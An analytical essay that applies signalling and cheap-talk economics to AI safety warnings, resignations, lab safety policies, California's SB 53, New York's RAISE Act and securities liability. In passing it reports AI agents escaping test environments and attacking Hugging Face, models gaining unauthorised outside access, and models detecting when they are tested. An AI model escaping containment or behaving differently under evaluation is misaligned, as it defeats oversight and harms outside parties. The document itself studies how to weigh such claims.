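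The delay had other possible explanations. Anthropic, then a young company, might have lacked the staff and computing power to serve millions of users, or might have thought its chatbot was not good enough to sell. It also might not have expected to lose much by waiting. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and the lead in consumer AI looks valuable mainly because ChatGPT then became so popular. The relevant cost is what Anthropic expected to lose at the time. If it had seen a 2% chance of a product worth $5 billion, the expected cost of waiting would have been $100 million.

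The timing of the launch doesn't show why the company waited. A company that had waited to avoid starting a race would launch once somebody else had started one, but so would a merely hesitant company, because ChatGPT had proved that people wanted chatbots. Internal forecasts and engineering records from 2022 would be much better evidence. If they showed a product ready to launch, enough computers to run it and a large expected profit, the ordinary explanations for the delay would fail.

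Another test is whether Anthropic held back again when it had a lead. In an online discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reports asking the company whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said it had none, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. The commenter read its safety policy as basing release decisions on the harm a model could do, regardless of what competitors had released. That is consistent with sincere concern, but it makes the 2022 delay poor evidence that Anthropic would again hold back a model just to avoid speeding up its rivals.

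### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before Amodei called for a slower pace. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there four months and that his first shares would have vested, or become his to keep, after six, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

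The length of Coxon's stay is disputed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined only in July, and critics who put his stay at six weeks. If his stay was that short, he gave up less by leaving, because he would have had to work longer to earn the shares.

Applying Spence's condition means comparing him with an opportunist in the same job, who could have stayed two more months, collected the shares and then issued the same warning. If the shares were worth $500,000 more than the work needed to earn them, the opportunist would lose $500,000 by leaving early. A sincere man who hated helping to build something he thought might kill everyone, and who would pay $400,000 to avoid two more months of it, would lose only $100,000 on balance. If speaking in September rather than November was worth $200,000 to either man, only the sincere one would leave early.

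But speaking in September may have been worth much more than that. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon attributes the attention he received mainly to timing. An opportunist might have feared that the public would lose interest by November.

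Coxon gained from leaving. According to paddo, his first post had 169 million views within five days. Gizmodo notes that he had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive beforehand, that a Wikipedia article about him appeared the next day, and that he now has more career options. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) repeats a claim from unnamed sources that a public relations firm was involved. Coxon had said he was not working with outside organisations, so the claim would bear on his candour if true. But a sincere person also wants people to hear his warning, so neither the exclusive nor a publicist would show that he was faking.

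He also could not have counted on so large an audience. By paddo's figures, Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI reached 6 million people, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post on leaving Anthropic reached about 1 million. A researcher who expected an audience of that size would have seen much less to gain.

His warning could raise the value of his OpenAI shares if fear advertises the power of AI, but he also suggested that governments might have to ban improvements in AI capabilities for a time, which would probably lower it. Selling the shares or giving them away would remove the doubt about this motive. His next job will also help show whether he is sincere. He said he was leaving the industry, and told *Wired* he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditor. By October he was proposing rules for New York City, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher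 Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026). Someone building a career as a critic might do all of this too, so turning down a lucrative offer that conflicted with his message would be stronger evidence.

On balance, the resignation is good evidence that Coxon believes the companies are racing recklessly. It is not evidence that he caught Anthropic breaking its rules, because he told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared it would have to later.

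Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and kept his job. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Many companies might fire an employee for writing this shortly before a stock-market listing, but Anthropic tolerates such talk, so the risk to him was probably small. The risk was even smaller for anyone who spoke up after Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

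### Earlier departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, risked a larger financial loss when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares he had already earned if he refused. He refused, although by his account the shares were about 85% of his family's wealth. In May, after the press reported the clause, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he lost nothing. But his refusal is still evidence of sincerity because of what he expected to lose when he made the decision.

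Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause is strong evidence that he wanted to be free to speak about the company, and fairly strong evidence that he distrusted it, because someone with no criticism to make would have signed and kept the money. He might instead have objected to such clauses on principle, whatever he thought of AI. But he went on to criticise the company and to help write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends badly, which supports the explanation that he distrusted OpenAI. He also gained a reputation from this work, though he could hardly have relied on that when he refused.

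Before OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause, listeners could not tell from silence alone whether a former employee was content or had signed away the right to complain.

Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligence, wrote as he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Because Anthropic also builds frontier AI, his move is better evidence that he thought OpenAI careless than that he thought frontier AI too dangerous to build. Mills mentions researchers who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. They gave up future pay, but an opportunist who wanted a new career could have left at the same point.

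### What companies give up

A company that withholds a finished model loses only the revenue it would have earned by selling it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts how OpenAI announced in February 2019 that its text generator GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up almost no revenue and received a great deal of publicity.

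Anthropic had more to lose in April 2026, when it declined to offer its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for broad release and gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first.

A shortage of computing power could also explain the decision to withhold the model, as could a wish to advertise it while selling it to the richest customers. The public release should follow repairs to the software that the model can attack if the reason was fear, or the arrival of new chips if it was capacity. An outsider also has to check who made the decision, because a company that withholds a model on a government's orders has not signalled anything about its own beliefs. The US Commerce Department had restricted two later Anthropic models,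 Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted those restrictions at the end of June 2026, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Companies often recover money they spend on safety research, because the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also teaches it to follow ordinary instructions, and customers pay for reliability. If a company spends $100 million on safety and $90 million of that improves the product, it has sacrificed only $10 million. Research that has no commercial use, or that could delay a profitable launch, is better evidence of concern. Actual spending is also better evidence than announced spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the team that Jan Leike co-led. When he resigned ten months later, he said that his team had sometimes struggled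 to get enough.

A company may support regulation of its own industry because it fears AI or because the rules would hurt its competitors more. The second motive is what critics call regulatory capture. An analysis from Fudan University argues that Amodei, by highlighting Anthropic's support for transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, presents early compliance to investors as an advantage. Anthropic was already publishing the kind of safety framework that the California law, SB 53, requires.

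A company's support for a law would be more informative if the company backed a clause that hurt it more than its rivals, such as a limit on the size of training runs when its own were the largest. Support should also count for more when the law has a real chance of passing. Records of what the company's lobbyists asked for in private would show whether it was trying to weaken a bill it praised in public.

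### What critics give up

A researcher who leaves a laboratory paying $1 million a year for a charity paying $100,000 gives up $900,000 every year he stays at the charity, which is an instalment cost. Someone no laboratory would have hired gives up nothing by taking the same charity job, even if he implies that he did. A listener can tell them apart by asking whether each left or turned down a laboratory job.

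Critics sometimes accept other kinds of hardship. In September 2025 an activist, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for several weeks. Few people would do that for a cause they didn't believe in, though some might do it for attention or for standing among fellow campaigners. One could test for those motives by checking whether he continued after the cameras left. But because he had no inside knowledge of AI, even certainty that he was sincere should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

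A campaigner might best show sincerity by announcing that a risk is smaller than he had said, since that could cost him donations. The announcement would be weaker evidence if a single wealthy donor had already guaranteed his budget. A rating group also risks losing money when it gives a low rating to a company in which its main funder has invested. SaferAI may take this risk when it rates Anthropic. But the funder may welcome that independence, in which case the low rating costs the group nothing. If funding fell after harsh ratings and the group kept issuing them, readers would have good reason to believe it meant them.

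Sceptics seldom have a chance to show their sincerity by sacrificing something for the claim that AI is safe. An investor who puts his savings into AI companies shows that he expects profits, but he could still fear extinction, because money kept elsewhere would be no use to him afterwards. Staying in a job at a frontier developer is no better evidence that someone thinks AI is safe, since Hubinger stays while putting the risk above 10%, as does a colleague who thinks it negligible.

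### Sincere people can be wrong

A sacrifice can raise a listener's estimate of the danger only as far as a warning she knew to be sincere would. Suppose her estimate starts at 10%, and an honest researcher would raise the alarm with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. An honest alarm is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so it raises her estimate to 18%. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a particular speaker would raise the alarm whatever he believed, his warning alone raises her estimate to 16%. A sacrifice that proves he is sincere adds two percentage points, bringing it to 18%, and further sacrifices cannot raise it.

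Proof of sincerity is more useful when the listener is more suspicious of the speaker. If a listener thought there was an even chance that a chief executive would raise the alarm whether or not he believed it, his warning would raise her estimate of the probability of danger to only 12%. A sacrifice that convinced her he was sincere would raise it to 18%. To go higher, she would need evidence that his judgement is good, or evidence about the danger that doesn't depend on him.

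People who make large sacrifices also tend to hold extreme opinions. In a hypothetical group of 100 honest researchers, estimates of a risk are spread evenly from zero to 20%, and the true figure is 10%. If only those above 16% are worried enough to quit, the public hears an average estimate of 18% from them. If quitting requires a larger sacrifice and only those above 19% do it, the average rises to 19.5%. The larger sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity, but the people who make it are less representative of the group. Someone who has given up a career for a belief also has one more reason to keep holding that belief.

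The public also hears about the few employees who leave but not about the thousands who stay. Suppose that, on average, 2.5 frontier employees a year would independently resign and publicly raise an alarm if there were no special danger, and five would if there were. At least one would do so in 92% of years without the danger and 99% of years with it, so news that somebody has resigned is almost no evidence of danger. The number of resignations is more informative. Exactly five in a year would be about 2.6 times as likely if the danger were real, while exactly one would be about six times as likely if it were not. The number would be less informative if the employees had persuaded one another to leave.

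Sincere caution can also turn out to be excessive. The people who withheld the full version of GPT-2 may well have been honestly worried, but when OpenAI released it in November 2019, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal estimate, as Stanciuc points out. Coxon told Mills that models can detect when they are being tested, and other researchers can check that claim without deciding whether to trust him.

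## Binding promises and penalties for false statements

Claimants who resign or shelve a product to back a warning lose something even when the warning is true. A penalty for false statements applies only when a claim turns out to be untrue, so in principle an honest speaker loses nothing. Penalties can also apply to reassuring claims, which people rarely have a chance to back by sacrificing something.

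### When lying is costly but possible

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for the sender to Crawford and Sobel's model, which grows with the size of the misstatement. The penalty can come from a fine after an audit, the effort of falsifying results or a dislike of lying.

Let s be a model's safety, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The developer knows s and claims that it is m. A regulator then chooses a response a, which she wants to equal s, while the developer wants it higher by b. The developer's loss is

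(a − s − b)² + k(m − s)²

where k measures how costly lies are. Complete honesty is not an equilibrium, because small lies are so cheap. If the regulator believed every claim, exaggerating by 0.01 would cost the developer 0.0001k and gain it about 0.02b. Developers therefore exaggerate, and the regulator learns to discount what they say. Over the range where she can still work out s, the exaggeration is

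m − s = (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b))

With b = 0.25 and k = 1, a developer whose model has a safety of 0.2 claims 0.40, and the regulator correctly infers 0.2. The developer still can't stop exaggerating, because if it truthfully claimed 0.2, the regulator would infer 0.06.

Claims cannot go above 1, so developers with safer models have less room to exaggerate. With these numbers, every developer whose model's safety is above 0.66 claims 1, and the regulator responds with 0.83. The table shows how this changes with the penalty for lying.

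| Cost of lying, k | Claim when true safety is 0.2 | Levels the regulator can work out exactly | Her response to a claim of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1 | Almost none | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | Below 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.40 | Below 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.26 | Below 0.90 | 0.95 |

When a speaker's bias is 0.25 and lying carries no penalty, the speaker's claims convey no information, so even a modest penalty for lying makes them much more informative. The least informative claim is the most extreme one in the direction of the speaker's bias. For a critic who exaggerates danger, that claim is "certain catastrophe".

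Kartik also asks whether the receiver should let the sender decide. When lying carries no penalty and b is below 0.25, a regulator does better on average by letting the developer choose the response than by hearing the developer's claim and choosing it herself. Penalties for lying weaken this case for self-regulation, because once k is at least 0.25, the regulator does better to hear the claim and decide for herself, at least when b is below 3/16.

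### How large a penalty would have to be

Most laws set a maximum fine instead of a cost that rises smoothly with the lie. A lie doesn't pay if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from being believed

The developer in the earlier example would lose $300 million in revenue from a six-month delay, or $50 million a month. Suppose a false statement about a worrying test result would spare it one month of delay. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that somebody uncovers the falsehood, a 50% chance that the state then sues and a 40% chance that the state wins. The chance of punishment is then 10%, so the penalty has to exceed $500 million for lying to cost more than it saves on average.

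A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $100,000, which this developer earns in about an hour and a half. Losing the trust of customers and staff would add to the cost, and the company would gain less from lying if regulators already discounted its claims. Fines are also limited, since no company can pay more than it is worth.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety policies. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

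Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The ban covers developers' false statements that either overstate or understate these risks, so it includes a false alarm about bioweapons but not a false claim that a chatbot is harmless to teenagers. Campaigners and sceptics face only general law, such as defamation, which rarely applies to forecasts.

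The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. The Act could in theory apply to an executive whose stake had led him to an unreasonable belief, which a rule against deliberate lies could not. But proving that a belief about future AI was unreasonable would be hard because experts' estimates differ widely.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The penalty clause covers only developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under it. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations when a company repeats a false statement. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. In the worked case, a $10 million penalty would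 have been a fiftieth of the amount needed.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The state's main case about safety assurances relies on older laws. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI replied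 that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The unfair competition law sets a lower penalty, up to $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication or each person misled as a violation. With 200,000 violations, the maximum total penalty would reach the $500 million in the worked case.

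According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for fraudulent misrepresentation and under the state's consumer law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The case mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but it shows that a state can sue over a false assurance without a special AI law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans certain false or misleading statements, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed in December 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The final version follows California's law more closely.

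New York has prepared to enforce the Act. Large developers can already register with a new oversight office, and the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office made its first full-time hire only in September. A small staff lowers the chance of detecting violations, which matters as much in the deterrence test as the size of the fine.

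The federal government may also challenge the Act. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that a presidential order directed the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A company that expects the courts to strike down the Act has less reason to fear its penalties.

### Statements to investors

Securities law is older and carries much larger penalties. It has applied in full to Anthropic since the company filed a prospectus in October 2026 and listed its shares in November. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained a material false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew it was misleading.

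If a company sells $10 billion of shares and the price falls 10% when a false safety claim comes to light, the buyers lose $1 billion. Even a 10% chance of having to repay that loss gives the company an expected cost of $100 million, which is a thousand times the expected cost of a single SB 53 fine and twice the gain from the lie.

A warning can also mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had told them that its risks had not materially changed even though it had already found a flaw exposing users' data. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, so it would be unwise for the company to tell investors only that this might happen.

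For statements outside a securities offering, such as interviews, shareholders generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts also treat opinions more leniently than facts. An executive who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2% is fairly safe from liability if he believes it, even if owning shares has influenced his estimate. He is at greater risk if an internal memo shows that he thought the chance was 10%, or that his safety team had told him it was.

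Securities law protects investors, not the public. If a company hides a danger that would mainly harm the public, its share price may barely move when the danger is revealed, and shareholders will then have few losses to claim.

Companies also face more risk from omitting a danger from a prospectus than from listing an unnecessary one. A warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence of what executives believe than the same warning in an interview, because their lawyers would probably have included it whether or not the executives believed it. But a specific assurance is stronger evidence in a prospectus than in an interview, because buyers can sue over it.

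### Insiders who can report a falsehood

Employees often know whether a public statement matches the test results. In the worked case, if protecting them raised the chance of uncovering a lie from 50% to 90%, the overall chance of punishment would rise from 10% to 18%. The penalty needed to deter the lie would fall from $500 million to about $278 million.

SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Contracts can't forbid such reports. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

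These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have qualified, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protection. The Act doesn't protect someone who goes to the press, so it would not have settled Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI over public criticism.

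The protections are in force, but it is hard to tell how often anyone has used them, because employee reports are exempt from public records requests and the attorney general's annual summaries do not begin until 2027.

SB 53 also offers informants no reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A reward gives informants a stake in the accusation, but investigators can check their claims against internal documents, so their motives matter less than a public campaigner's.

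### Safety policies as promises

Developers began publishing safety policies voluntarily. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly tied safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities were.

Both companies later loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Its revised policy provides for outside review of some risk reports, but Anthropic judges whether certain conditions for a full review apply, such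 as whether it has significantly redacted a report.

The companies' reason is that a promise to stop unilaterally can do harm. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause and the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. A sincere company could well believe this, but the argument has been available since the race began, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise in 2023.

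SB 53 has made these policies partly legally binding, because a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own. The first public dispute came in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its policy required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the policy called for extra safeguards at that level in case a model deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

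OpenAI replied that its policy required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not. The company admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the company can decide what its promise meant after the model is ready, outsiders should give little weight to any part of the policy that depends on such a judgement.

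The Act doesn't require the promise to be demanding. A company that names an exact threshold risks a fine, but one that writes "we may consider a pause" can hardly break that promise. Lawyers will therefore tend to favour the vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in many policies. The Act also makes an exact commitment better evidence than it was before, because the company accepts some legal risk by making it.

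A developer can still revise an exact commitment, as long as it publishes the new policy and a justification within 30 days. If there is a 3% chance each month that it will withdraw a particular promise, that promise has a 97% chance of surviving one month, 69% of surviving a year and 33% of surviving three years. The promise is then a good guide to how the company will treat its next model, but not the later models that worry people most. These survival odds are too high if the company is most likely to revise a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

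If a company had to give six months' notice before weakening its policy, the promise would bind it for at least that long, and critics could object before the change took effect. A company could also make its promise to someone who must agree to any change. When California cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the attorney general signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Hugging Face attack happened the following year, so binding a company to a procedure evidently doesn't guarantee that the procedure will work.

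### When liability produces silence

Kartik extends his model to let the sender stay silent without penalty. Unravelling still occurs in the equilibrium he describes, so nobody stays silent. Real audiences in the disclosure experiments were less suspicious of silence than in the model, so a penalty that applies only to speech can push companies to say less.

Suppose a developer would gain $2 million in goodwill from a candid account of its worries about its model, but there is a 1% chance that a court would wrongly find the account misleading. With the $500 million penalty from the worked case, the expected penalty is $5 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so an honest developer keeps quiet. Capping the penalty at $1 million would largely remove this problem but would do little to deter lies.

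A company's candid warnings about AI can also be used against it in a lawsuit over something else, so lawyers might advise executives to sound less worried. In its complaint, California points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the Hugging Face attack was entirely foreseeable. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that consumer and online safety groups have asked a court to halt the development of more advanced models. In their complaint, the groups quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

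Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, says in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the terms "foreseeable" and "material" in the new laws let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable, and that companies would not have to "catastrophize". This may spare readers some far-fetched scenarios, but it also lets companies leave out the risks that experts disagree about most and on which the public would most like to know a developer's view.

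When omitting a warning is risky, as in a prospectus, lawyers prefer boilerplate, standard warnings that fit any company. If 99% of companies with dangerous models and 96% of those without print the same warning, its likelihood ratio is 1.03, and a reader learns almost nothing from it. A specific disclosure, such as the date a model broke out of a test and what it reached, is more informative because it can't be copied into every filing.

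Defenders of liability reply that the law can protect honest statements and require important ones. In the example above, suppose a safe harbour, a rule that shields statements made in good faith, cut the chance of wrongly punishing an honest developer from 1% to 0.2%. It would also help some liars, lowering their chance of punishment from 10% to 8%, so the penalty would have to rise to $625 million to keep lying unprofitable. Speaking honestly would then carry an expected penalty of $1.25 million, less than the $2 million it brings in.

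SB 53 combines the two approaches and includes a good-faith exception. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments for each new model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep the full version for five years.

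A duty to report helps only if it covers the events that matter. The legislature narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. According to Mission Local, a state official told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The public learned the details because OpenAI published an account and let outside researchers investigate part of the attack. California sued the company three months later.

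## Track records, forecasts and bets

A court can check a company's statement about a finished test against the results, but it can do little about a sincere forecast that puts risk far too low. Reputation can in principle provide a check on such forecasts, because people may stop listening to a speaker who is repeatedly wrong, even if he has broken no law. But wanting a good reputation also gives people reasons to misreport, and some forecasts are never followed by an outcome that could prove them wrong.

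### Truthful until it pays to lie

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers listeners who don't know an adviser's motives. An adviser with bad motives can earn trust by giving accurate information, then exploit that trust by lying when the stakes are high enough.

Suppose a developer would lose a reputation worth $100 million if it lied. Lying about a minor fault to save $5 million would leave it worse off, but lying to bring forward a flagship launch by six months, worth $300 million in the earlier example, would leave it better off. Ten truthful reports about minor faults are therefore no evidence that the developer will be truthful about the flagship, since an honest company and an opportunist would both have made them. If the opportunist had instead had a 20% chance of lying in each case, the ten truthful reports would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8¹⁰, or about 9, in favor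 of honesty. A listener should look for past cases where telling the truth cost the developer a lot of money.

Reputation also stops constraining anyone who expects not to need it much longer, such as an executive about to sell his shares or a company that expects to win the AI race outright.

### Why honest advisers shade the truth

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but fears seeming biased. In Morris's example, a social scientist who isn't racist has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. She may recommend affirmative action anyway so that policymakers will listen to her on other subjects.

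Morris's model works the same way for AI. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and an honest adviser's evidence is correct 80% of the time. The listener thinks her adviser is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist who always warns. If he says there is no danger, she knows he is honest, even if he turns out to be wrong. If he warns and the danger is real, her confidence in his honesty falls from 50% to 44%, because honest advisers sometimes miss real dangers and alarmists never do. If he warns and there is no danger, it falls to 17%.

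An honest adviser therefore loses some trust even when his warning is correct. Keeping quiet leads to a worse decision now but gives him more influence later. With these numbers, he would suppress a warning he believed if the next decision mattered more than about twelve times as much as this one. Someone who thinks the really dangerous models are still to come could easily judge that it does. An honest employee of an AI company, whom listeners suspect of playing down danger, is instead tempted to sound more worried than he is.

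Morris finds that if advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information. But in his model, reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps the listener identify them. Which effect is largest depends on the model's parameters.

Experts may care more about looking well informed than about looking unbiased. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), a listener hears an expert's report, later sees what happened and then judges his skill. In the simplest case, an expert who is right 80% of the time reports honestly only if the listener's starting estimate is between 20% and 80%. Suppose she thinks the chance of danger is 5%, and his evidence points to danger. His estimate rises only to 17%, so a warning would probably prove wrong and make him look unskilled, and he says there is no danger. Her estimate stays at 5%, although his evidence should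 have more than tripled it.

*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) finds that, in a richer model, an expert can at best convey which way his evidence points, but not how strongly. If an expert knows his own ability and listeners expect to hear his overall estimate, he has a reason to exaggerate it, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme views.

### Scoring a forecast

The expert with the 17% estimate hides it because his audience will judge him only as right or wrong. A *proper scoring rule* removes that reason. It is a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster expects his best mark by stating the probability he really believes. The best known is the Brier score,

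(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are good. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The expert expects to score 0.14 if he says 17%, and 0.17 if he says there is no chance of danger.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people whose forecasts can be scored. Most were junior AI professionals, and three-quarters of all respondents saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. In one set of questions, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models.

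| Risk rating | Median forecast that it would rise | Did it rise? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Three related questions are too few to show a lack of skill, but they do show that this worried group underestimated a danger. OpenAI also decided the outcomes through its own ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody can score the forecasts about it.

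Many scorecards don't give the probability assigned to each forecast. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if every event had seemed unlikely beforehand, but poor if most had seemed certain. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is easier to judge because it gave five tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the first group and one of the second.

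### The problem of rare disasters

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 10%. The first forecast implies a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, that ten years pass without a catastrophe, and the second implies 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35. If ten such years pass, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first forecaster is only about 2.6, and a listener who began with equal confidence in the two would be 72% confident in the first. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the ratio by 1.1, so it takes about 31 years to reach 20 to 1.

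A single catastrophe would shift the ratio tenfold the other way if people survived it, but extinction would leave nobody to score the forecast. A forecaster who warns of extinction can therefore only lose credibility over time, even if his figure is right.

The solution is to score forecasts of earlier, more frequent events that are linked to the disaster. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will become uncontrollable. She puts the chance of models breaking out of a secure test within a year at 60% if AI will become uncontrollable and 20% if it won't. A breakout would raise her 10% estimate to 25%. A sceptic who thinks breakouts are equally likely either way, perhaps because he sees them as ordinary software faults, should not change his estimate at all. People have to agree beforehand on what an indicator would show, or each side will interpret the result as it likes.

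### How forecasters have done

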